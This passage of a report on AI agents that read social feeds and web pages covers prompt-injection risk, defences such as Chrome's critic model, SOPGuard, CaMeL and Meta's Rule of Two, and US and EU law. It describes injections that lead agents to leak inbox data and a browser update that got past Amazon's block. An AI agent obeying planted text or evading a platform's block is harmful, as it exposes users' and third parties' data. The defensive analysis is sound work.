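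A user who had to review all of these would soon stop taking them seriously. An agent that only reads a feed would do better to skip the flagged posts and list them at the end of the summary. Missing a few harmless posts matters little, and the user can review the list without hurrying. This would work less well for an agent that handles email, where a skipped message might be important.

### Why the attacks are not independent

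The calculation unrealistically treats each malicious post as an independent trial. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already had an injection then. An agent may therefore encounter the same text many times. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks, and people who use the same tool will probably plant similar text.

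This repetition can lower the risk for one user. Suppose all 7.3 malicious posts are copies of one text, and there is a 1% chance that the text always works on the user's agent and a 99% chance that it never does. The user's yearly chance of a successful attack is then 1% instead of 7%, although a user whose agent is vulnerable to the text would suffer seven successful attacks instead of one.

Correlation between users makes the risk much less predictable for a company with a million users. Most of them may run the same model, and many may follow the same popular accounts. In the extreme case, a single text reaches all of them and works on everyone or no one. If the chance of it working on everyone were 7% a year, it would harm an average of 70,000 people a year, almost the same as in the independent case. But all million users would be harmed about once every fourteen years and none in the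 other years, so a first year without harm would be poor evidence that the product is safe.

Malicious posts can also arrive in bursts, as they did on Moltbook, and some attackers choose their targets, so a journalist or a company's finance director might attract far more hostile posts than the average user. However, the calculation also leaves out that a vendor that notices an attack early can block it before most agents have read it.

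### What is unknown about private feeds

The biggest gap in the evidence is the share of posts in logged-in feeds that are malicious, which probably varies enormously. A feed that shows only posts from close friends should contain very few, unless someone has taken over a friend's account. A feed that includes public comments, advertisements and recommended posts gives strangers many more ways to reach the agent. The platform's ranking also determines which posts an agent sees. Ranking that promotes popular posts could either keep an injection out of most feeds or show it to millions of people.

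The number of posts an agent reads is easier to find out, but few users would know it. It depends on how often the agent runs, how far it scrolls and whether it opens the comments. When the risk is small, doubling the number of posts roughly doubles the risk.

The success rate for a real product is also uncertain. Researchers can test a model, but companies add detectors, approval prompts and limits on actions, and may change them at any time. A single rate also would not measure how much harm attacks do, because an injection that spoils a summary counts the same as one that empties a bank account.

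Platforms could estimate the encounter rate by searching their own feeds and publishing only totals, not posts. Companies that run browser agents could do the same with the pages their agents read. Perplexity presumably knows how many pages its agent read during the year in which the classifier flagged 603,000 of them. If it published that total with the 58,036 confirmed injections, and broke both down by forums, email and other kinds of site, people could replace the invented rate of one in 100,000 with one from real use.

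## Limits on the sites that Google Chrome's agent can use

Nobody knows how often a feed agent will encounter a prompt injection, but the frequency matters less if a deceived agent can do little harm. Google designed Chrome's agent partly on this principle. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the design in December 2025, seven weeks before Google released the agent's main feature, auto browse. The model that plans the agent's steps has to read web pages, which Parker concedes makes it "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. Google therefore added safeguards that should still work when that model is fooled.

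### A critic that never sees the page

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action before the browser carries it out and approves it only if it serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page text, so instructions planted in a post cannot reach it directly. It can also block an attack without recognising it as one. If the user's goal is to buy a T-shirt, for example, the critic can reject opening an inbox because that is unrelated to the purchase. After a rejection, the planning model tries something else, and after repeated failures it can return the task to the user.

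Google also designed two lists of sites for each task. The agent can read the sites on both lists, but can click and type only on those on the second. If a page embeds material from a site on neither list, such as an advertisement, Chrome does not pass that material to the model. A version of the critic must approve any new site before the agent opens it. Because a web address can carry private data, ordinary software limits the model to writing known, public addresses.

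In Zenity's terms, the lists are partly a hard boundary, because software enforces them, and partly a soft one, because a model decides which sites to include. This division seems sensible because that model hasn't read the hostile text. The model can still make mistakes, particularly if the user's request is vague.

The agent also asks for confirmation before sensitive steps. Chrome checks a fixed list to decide when to ask about banking and medical sites, and the agent asks before Google's password manager signs in to a site. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", which suggests that a model may have to judge when to ask.

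### Tom's forum and Tom's inbox

Suppose Tom asks an agent with both lists to do one of three jobs on his neighbourhood forum:

| Tom's request | Forum | Email | What a planted post might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's posts | Read only | No access | Distort the summary |
| Answer neighbours' questions | Read and write | No access | Put words in a reply under Tom's name |
| Find the dish Tom promised by email to bring to the street party, and post it in the party thread | Read and write | Read only | Get the agent to post something else from the inbox |

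In the first job, the agent should be unable to open Tom's inbox even if a forum post completely fools the planning model into trying. Email is on neither list, and the critic has no reason to add it for a summary of the forum. The same limit would have kept Comet out of the inbox in Brave's demonstration.

The street party is the hard case because Tom's request requires the agent to read his email and write on the forum, so the lists permit the whole route that an attacker would use. A helpful reply and a leak differ only in whether the text says "potato salad" or contains a login code. Parker does not specify whether the critic sees the text that the agent is about to post. A confirmation that displays the full reply would let Tom catch the leak if he reads it.

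### What Google has changed since

The first version was simpler than the design and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. An agent asked to summarise Tom's forum might therefore also have had permission to post there, and Google would have depended on the critic or a confirmation to stop an unwanted reply.

Berschadski (2026) restated the design in August in *Future Mode Part 2*. He describes the critic and the limit on sites but does not mention a separate read-only list. He also reports that Chrome's history now marks the background pages an agent visited, and that companies can apply their rules against data leaks to agents as well as employees. Google offers up to $20,000 for reporting a breach of the agent's security boundaries, much less than Meta's maximum for a prompt injection against Muse.

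Meanwhile, Google has expanded the agent's access. Auto browse launched on 28 January 2026, when Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) described it as an assistant for jobs such as shopping and comparing travel prices. In May, Google launched Gemini Spark, a background assistant (PPC Land, *Gemini Spark blocks EU and UK users as Google adds 160 countries*, 2026). *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) announced on 30 July that Spark could use Chrome with the user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords. Spark hands payments back to the user. In October, Google brought auto browse to subscribers in India on Android and desktop computers (Kanchwala, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, 2026).

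Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. If the user's computer is off, Spark may switch to a remote browser, where it stops whenever a site requires a login. This usefully limits what it can do unattended. But Google also calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk", and users can't easily monitor an assistant that works in the background.

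Parker reports that Google measures attack success rates with automated tests, but gives no figures. In outside tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found no working injection against Chrome's agent in early 2026, but Zenity demonstrated an attack on it in August.

### A same-origin policy for agents

Chrome's lists limit which sites an agent can use, but an agent with access to two sites can still carry data between them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, proposed checking each such transfer. An origin is a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. Under their definition, an agent violates the same-origin policy when it automatically moves data from one origin to another without the user's authorisation. They call the violation "passive" if no attacker is involved and "proactive" if planted text causes it.

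For their June 2026 paper, the researchers built imitations of ten kinds of private site, including banks, inboxes and pharmacies. They also imitated five services where leaked data might reach other people: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In each test of a proactive violation, the user gave the agent an ordinary task on a private site and then another on one of the five services, where the researchers had planted text. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

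The tests covered three open-source systems and two commercial browsers, Comet and ChatGPT Atlas. Testers ran each of the 50 pairings of sites three times by hand in each commercial browser. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked it in 92 of 150. Atlas leaked it most often on Google Forms, in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 12 of 30 on GitHub. This may be because entering personal details is a normal part of filling in a form.

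These rates are far higher than the roughly 1% that other researchers found for injections copied from the public web. In these tests, the researchers wrote each injection to suit its page, placed it where the agent had to deal with it, and made sure the agent had just handled the private data. Because these conditions favour the attacker, the results don't show how often a typical user would lose data.

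Passive violations, which need no attacker, occurred only when a page embedded a page from another site. When the user then asked for a summary of everything to be written in a text box, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the embedded data every time. The researchers saw no violations when the agent visited the two sites separately and encountered no planted text.

The SOPGuard defence labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent writes a summary, a model identifies which labelled items the agent used, and SOPGuard applies those items' labels to the summary. If the agent then tries to enter that text on a site with a different origin, SOPGuard stops it and asks the user. This reduced violations in BrowserOS to zero in the main tests, although attacks that also tried to mislead the labelling raised the rate slightly. Detectors of hostile pages did worse. WARD, for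 example, missed almost none of these pages but wrongly flagged 26% to 47% of clean ones, depending on the service.

SOPGuard seemed to have little effect on how well BrowserOS completed tasks, though tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. On one set of web tasks, BrowserOS's score with GPT-5.4 went from 0.328 to 0.324, a difference that was not statistically significant. The scores do not measure how often a user would have to approve a transfer, which matters more for an agent that works overnight.

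In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the origin is the wrong thing to check. One of their tests asked an agent to compare a discount on one site with the usual price on another. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, although the agent was only transferring a product's name. In another test, a private message on a social network led the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile on the same network. SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the address became public in all 25 runs.

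Overall, 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks in these tests succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. The tests deliberately gave the attacker control of the model's response whenever it read hostile text, so these rates are not a forecast of everyday attacks. Half of the attacks aimed to make the agent take an unauthorised action, which SOPGuard does not check for, rather than leak data. But the profile example is a fair objection, because a same-origin policy would let an agent copy private messages into public threads if Tom's forum has both at the same address.

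### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts combinations of abilities instead of sites. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta advises them to give an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

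An agent that needs all three properties should work only with human approval or another reliable check. Willison's lethal trifecta partly inspired the rule, but the last property also covers harmful actions that leak no data.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a spam email and forwards the user's private mail to an attacker. Its developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, or require approval before it writes to anyone except trusted recipients. Each option would stop the attack but also remove something people want from an email assistant. Tom's forum agent is easier to restrict. It already reads strangers' posts and uses his login, so the rule would stop it from posting replies, which it doesn't need to do to write a summary.

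The rule applies to each session separately, and an agent can start a new session with an empty context. Memory complicates this, because notes saved from the forum can enter a later session in which the agent never opens the forum. Developers would have to treat such notes as untrusted input, or the agent could have all three properties without anyone noticing.

Meta acknowledged that the rule works poorly for background processes, where human approval can be "disruptive or ineffective". It hoped that other software might eventually supervise them. Muse, which Meta launched about ten months later, can have all three properties at once and relies on Sentinel to check what it sends out.

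### CaMeL's separate planner and reader

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, also partly inspired Chrome's critic. It goes further by making the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. Another model reads the pages or emails and extracts the information that the program needs. It has no tools.
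3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks those records against a policy and allows or denies the action.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor, explains that the records are necessary because separating the two models protects only the choice of steps. Hostile text could still change the data that a legitimate step uses, such as the address on an email.

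Suppose Tom asks CaMeL to find the date of the street party on the forum and add it to his calendar. A hostile post might make the reading model return the wrong date, but it could not make the agent open Tom's email, because the program has no step for doing that.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. AgentDojo tests agents that use tools such as email and calendars, and it suits CaMeL's approach because each tool has a known purpose. On a web page, the same click might buy something, answer a stranger or open an advertisement, and the planner has to prepare for pages it hasn't seen.

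*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner wrote programs with branches for the different things that might appear there. The average program contained 41 tool calls and about 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in AgentDojo.

Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation, the new system completed 31 (28%) on its first attempt and 62 within five. A user who needs a bill paid once can't take the best of five attempts. Newer models may plan better, and the choice of planner affected the results most. But they also found that misleading material on a page could still steer the agent down a harmful branch of its own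 plan, for example to a malicious website.

CaMeL fits a request such as "add the party to my calendar" much better than "deal with whatever comes in". For the second request, the planner can't write all the steps in advance because they depend on messages the agent hasn't read yet. Many people want a background agent for this kind of work.

### Harm within a permitted site

A list of sites cannot let the agent check a balance but block transfers at the same bank, or let it read posts but block Tom's reply box below them. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a system designed to set limits within a page. It removes material the task doesn't need, makes other people's text read-only, and disables buttons irrelevant to the request. For Tom's summary, it would leave the posts visible but disable the reply box and account settings.

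To decide what a button does, a model examines only the button and the parts of the page's code that contain it. In a survey of more than 1,500 popular sites, this method and the system's other checks left about 0.1% of the sampled paths to page elements open to manipulation. Across the main attack tests, Prismata reduced the attacks' success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without attacks, the agent's task success rate fell only from 29.9% to 26.6%, although the agent was already failing most of its tasks.

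Zverev and colleagues went further with SPIDES, which relies on trusted websites to label their own content. A shop would label customer reviews as untrusted and saved card details as private. SPIDES hides both from the agent until it needs them. Once the agent reads a review, it needs the user's approval before it can click or submit anything on a site where the user might have an account.

SPIDES blocked every attack in tests, even though the researchers assumed that planted text would always control the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent completed about 86% of ordinary tasks, compared with 91% without protection. However, websites would have to add and maintain the labels, and a forum that labelled a stranger's post as trusted would undo much of the protection. The labels also can't distinguish every recipient within one site, so some leaks between people on the same forum could still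 occur.

SPIDES also averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task. At that rate, an agent that ran every half hour would interrupt its user about 88 times a day, though a simple summary should need far fewer requests. The tests also assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request, but most of the developers in Anthropic's test did much worse than that.

WebMCP lets websites provide tools for visiting agents to use. In *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, Montti (2026) reported in June that Google warns in its guidance that agents can be manipulated through these tools. An agent therefore shouldn't trust every tool a site provides just because the site is on its list.

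### Misleading summaries and lost usefulness

None of these limits ensures that a summary is true. Meta explicitly excludes misinformation in an agent's answer from the Rule of Two, and Villa and Tan likewise exclude fake reviews when the user has asked the agent to read reviews. Even a perfectly restricted agent may repeat a false phone number for Tom's bank, and no limit on the agent will stop him from calling it. Showing the source beside each claim would at least let him see that the number came from a forum post rather than the bank.

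How much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness depends on its job. An agent that summarizes a feed can still write a good summary if it cannot open email or post replies. But an assistant that manages a household across email, a calendar, shops and a forum needs to move information between them, so each restriction removes a job or adds an approval request.

One compromise is to let the model that reads the forum pass on only a number or a choice from a fixed list. Zverev and colleagues tested an earlier defence of this kind. It blocked every attack that relied on planted instructions, but false data still led the agent to take the wrong action in 43.3% to 63.3% of runs, depending on the model. The test included only six such scenarios, so the percentages are rough. A hostile post could still put the street party on the wrong day in Tom's calendar, but it couldn't pass the agent an instruction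 to search his inbox. A wrong date is easy to correct, but a false number could do much more damage if the agent were paying a bill.

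## Permission from the user, the platform and other people

Even when an agent's actions are limited, it may still lack permission to read a page. A user can let an agent use their login to a neighbourhood forum, but a company runs the forum and other people wrote the posts. US courts have dealt mostly with the company's permission, while European data protection law does more to protect the people who wrote the posts.

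### Facebook v. Power Ventures and hiQ v. LinkedIn

In 2008, Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their accounts on several social networks in one place. Facebook users let Power into their accounts, and Power used that access for a promotion that sent messages to the users' friends. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and carried on.

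Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Power had broken the law. Power could at first have thought that the users' permission was enough, but after Facebook's letter it needed Facebook's permission too. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. After the bank throws that person out, the friend's permission is not enough for them to return.

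Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) takes the case to mean that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have agreed to it. But the court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Power lost because it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it directly to stop.

hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn also sent a letter, but in 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, reasoning that a page anyone can view has no permission to revoke. However, Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes what happened next. A lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and the case ended with hiQ agreeing to a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban. A company can therefore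 win the argument about hacking and still lose under contract law.

A friends-only post is behind a login, so a feed agent's position is closer to Power's than to hiQ's. But Power was a separate company that entered Facebook on its users' behalf, while a browser agent may run on the user's own computer. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tested whether this difference matters.

### What Amazon and Perplexity argued

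Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports what followed, according to Amazon's complaint. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent a formal demand on 31 October and sued in early November.

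Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity knew Amazon had refused Comet access, even though customers had given it permission to enter their accounts. The same argument had beaten Power. The complaint called this a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025).

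Amazon (2025) also raised security objections in its October letter. It said Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It added that hiding the agent interfered with Amazon's own efforts to manage risk. Perplexity had declined to have Comet's assistant identify itself with a user-agent string, the label a browser sends to each site. Amazon's security concerns had substance, whatever its other motives. Brave published its attack on Comet the day after Amazon put up the barrier.

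Perplexity replied that its users, not the company, had accessed Amazon's computers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This was its strongest legal point. It also argued that Amazon cared less about security than about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements. FindLaw reports that Amazon disputed this and said the assistant would make shopping worse. The letter's example is that Comet did not offer customers the option of adding an item to a delivery already on its way. This is inconvenient for customers, but it is a weak reason to call Perplexity an intruder.

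### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She reasoned that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained from them. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

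At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung returned to the borrowed key analogy, saying that one way to see the case was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. According to Stockopedia, he added that much would depend on choosing the right analogy.

On 4 August the three judges chose a different one and cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out their reasoning. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and carries out the instructions they send back in the user's browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

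The court then decided that the assistant was the user's tool, so Perplexity was not using it to enter Amazon's computers indirectly. The assistant itself could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read that word to mean a person or a company. Finally, the judges noted that the CFAA is a criminal law, so courts should resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were liable, customers who used Comet might be committing a crime by helping it.

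The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* rather than overruling it, reasoning that the earlier court had assumed Power was accessing Facebook and had focused on whether it was allowed to. Here Perplexity wasn't accessing anything, so they did not have to decide whether a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

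The result seems right for a criminal statute, since few people would call a shopper with an AI assistant a hacker. But the reasoning depends on which computer sends the request. That makes little difference to the shopper or the shop, because Comet could do the same things in the same account from a data centre.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, but it covers only the temporary order, and the lawsuit continues in the lower court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of giving the appeals court a false account of what Perplexity's servers did. If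 Amazon can show that those servers did contact its store, the ruling would lose its main factual support.

### Agents that run in the cloud

Muse and OpenAI's dots open websites in browsers on their providers' computers, so they don't fit the description that led the court to side with Perplexity. Ropes & Gray warns that access by an agent that contacts a website's servers directly might count as access by its developer, and that greater autonomy could also change the legal analysis. The court relied on the idea of a user directing a tool, which fits someone asking Comet to find batteries better than it fits a dot repeatedly visiting a forum while its user sleeps.

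The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. This is sensible legal advice, but it may weaken security by pushing developers away from cloud browsers, which keep their logins separate, and towards a design that exposes more of the user's accounts to prompt injection.

On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse without waiting for a court to rule on cloud agents, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violates the conditions they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, seemed to store customers' credentials and scraped account data. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. Both claims about credentials may be accurate, since Muse stores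 them but keeps them away from the agent.

That notice was addressed to customers, who may have the most to lose under contract law. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its decision left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, worries that if websites rely more on such terms, Comet users could take on serious legal liability without knowing it, just by failing to check whether each site permits their software. A lawsuit against an ordinary customer seems unlikely, if only because it would bring bad publicity. A site is more likely to close the customer's account, which would be a severe penalty for someone with years of photos or messages in it.

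### What social networks' terms allow

Social networks generally don't distinguish between a person's own agent and a company that copies pages in bulk. These were the main rules at four of them in 2025:

| Network | Rule on automated access |
|---|---|
| Facebook | None without Meta's permission, even when the user is logged in |
| X | Only through the interfaces that X publishes, and scraping needs written consent |
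| LinkedIn | No bots or other unauthorised automated methods for using the site, including to send messages, comment or like posts |
| Reddit | None unless Reddit's terms or a separate agreement allow it |

Read literally, these rules forbid Tom from sending an agent to check his feed every half hour. Facebook also tells users not to share their passwords or give anyone else access to their accounts. It is less clear what counts as automated access. Blind people use screen readers, which also process pages automatically, and no network would want to ban them. An assistant that summarises one open page on request is similar to a screen reader, but an agent that reads thousands of posts overnight is much closer to what the rules were written to stop.

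An official connector avoids the problem, but the network decides who gets one. Meta built connectors to Facebook and Instagram for Muse, so its own agent has the permission that a rival would have to request. X builds its assistant, Grok, into the site. A network's own agent doesn't break the network's rules, but a planted post could mislead it as easily as any other agent.

### Security and competition

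Platforms have a stronger security reason to refuse agents than Perplexity's complaints about advertising suggest. Often only the platform could notice misuse like Zenity's WhatsApp messages and Amazon order happening across many accounts, and this is harder to notice when the agent looks like an ordinary person. A social network also has to consider users' friends, who never agreed to the risk of receiving messages from a hijacked account.

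The competition argument is that a platform can use security as an excuse to keep out tools that serve its customers better than it does. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The judges had some sympathy for Perplexity and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, backed Perplexity by joining EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute also supported Perplexity. These groups have long worried about laws that let a website decide which software its visitors may use, and they have little interest in Perplexity's sales.

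Much of the conflict is about whether agents should identify themselves. If they did, platforms could apply extra checks to them, such as slowing down an agent that suddenly messaged everyone. But a platform could also use that identification to block every rival's agent at once, which is presumably why Perplexity refused to provide it. A fair rule would require agents to identify themselves and let platforms block them only for stated security reasons that also apply to the platform's own agent. Amazon in effect rejects that limit on blocking when it compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

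The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, to give users and third parties they authorise continuous access to the data those users have provided or generated there. This could help an agent that manages a user's own posts, but it doesn't clearly cover posts written by the user's friends, which are most of what a feed agent reads.

That gap reflects a difference between shopping and social media. An Amazon customer who sends an agent to reorder batteries mostly exposes their own information. When Tom sends an agent to Facebook, much of what it collects is about other people, such as Maya, who wrote about her illness for her friends. Tom and Facebook may both agree to this without anyone asking Maya for permission.

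### Whether Maya has to consent

Suppose Tom and Maya live in Ireland, where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Maya's post is personal data because it relates to an identifiable person, and the number of friends who can see it doesn't change that.

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear action. An organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove it, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. Maya hasn't given this consent, since she doesn't know that Tom has an agent. Tom can't consent for her either, even by approving a clear prompt on his screen.

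But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and a provider would probably rely on another, legitimate interests. The provider must have a lawful purpose, need the data for that purpose, and show that the person's interests don't outweigh its own. People's reasonable expectations are an important part of that last step, so the law may lead to much the same result as contextual integrity. A summary that the provider then deletes might well pass, but an hourly profile of Maya looks much harder to justify, because Tom can keep up with his friends without one.

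The provider would find it even harder to justify using information about Maya's illness, because the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a further exception applies. One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that social media users do this only if they have clearly chosen settings that open the information to an unlimited number of people. Maya chose "friends only", so this exception does not cover the information about her illness.

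It is not settled how strictly this prohibition applies to an agent that comes across such a post by accident. In 2019 the Court of Justice applied the prohibition to search engines mainly when someone asks for a result to be removed. An agent provider could argue that it also cannot know what a page contains before its software reads it. That argument is reasonable for the first reading, but weaker once the agent has extracted enough from the post to save a note about Maya's health.

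### Tom's exemption and the provider's duties

The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", and its introduction gives correspondence and using social networks as examples. Tom can read Maya's post, tell his wife about it and write it in his diary without needing a legal ground. The exemption probably also covers asking an agent for a private summary.

In 2003 the Court of Justice refused to apply the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had written on a public website about her colleagues, including one colleague's injured foot. In 2014 it refused again when a Czech homeowner's security camera also filmed the street. Tom would therefore probably lose the exemption if his agent published its summary of the neighbourhood forum, or if he used the agent to look for customers among his friends. He might not notice that he had lost it, because the agent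 would be reading the same posts in the same way.

The company that runs the agent can't rely on Tom's exemption, which covers only individuals. According to the GDPR's introduction, the law still applies to organisations that provide the means for personal activities. An email provider is in the same position. Its customers can write what they like about their relatives, but the provider has to protect the messages and can't use them however it wants.

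The company's duties to Maya depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which only handles it on someone else's instructions. A provider that only produces Tom's summary and then deletes the text looks like a processor. If it also trains its models on the text, it becomes a controller for that use, because the purpose is its own. A controller that gets personal data from someone else normally has to tell the person the data is about within a month, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. People also have rights to see the data, object to its use and, in many cases, have it erased. These rights would give Maya a way to challenge a page about her that she doesn't have under Muse's own settings.

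A note that the agent saves without being asked is a harder case. Tom wanted help with his friends' news, but the provider decided that the agent should keep a page on each friend and what each page should contain. This seems to make the provider at least partly a controller, since Tom might never have thought of such a page. No court appears to have decided this question for a consumer agent. The question would be different for OpenClaw, whose developers publish software and don't receive Tom's data. The company whose model the agent uses does receive it, unless Tom runs a model on his own computer, in which case there may be no company for Maya to complain to.

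### What regulators have said about agents

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a very similar law, published its early thinking on agentic AI in January 2026. It said organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or deploy, so they can't excuse themselves by saying an agent acted on its own. The office also warned about defining an agent's purposes so broadly that it can do almost anything, agents that take in more information than a task needs, and confusion over who is responsible when several companies supply parts of one system.

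The first two warnings apply directly to feed agents. "Keep up with my friends" is a natural request, but it sets almost no limit on what the agent may read or how long it may keep the result. A provider could narrow the request, for example to summarising today's posts and deleting the saved data tomorrow, without asking Tom to write detailed terms.

Spain's regulator followed in February 2026 with guidance on agentic AI, which likewise leaves responsibility with the organisation that uses an agent. The same month, the Dutch regulator warned people not to use OpenClaw and similar agents on systems that hold sensitive information. The Dutch warning is the most useful of these for individuals because it doesn't depend on working out who is a controller. But it is easier to follow for a folder of tax returns than for a social feed, where Tom can't know in advance which friend will post about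 an illness.

None of this guidance fully explains how a provider should answer someone in Maya's position. If she asked Meta for a copy of everything it holds about her, a complete answer would include notes on Tom's machine, which could reveal that he had asked his agent how to end their friendship. The GDPR says that giving one person a copy must not harm the rights of others, so Meta would have to protect Tom's privacy as well as Maya's. It would first have to search Tom's private workspace, which it has promised him its staff won't look inside.
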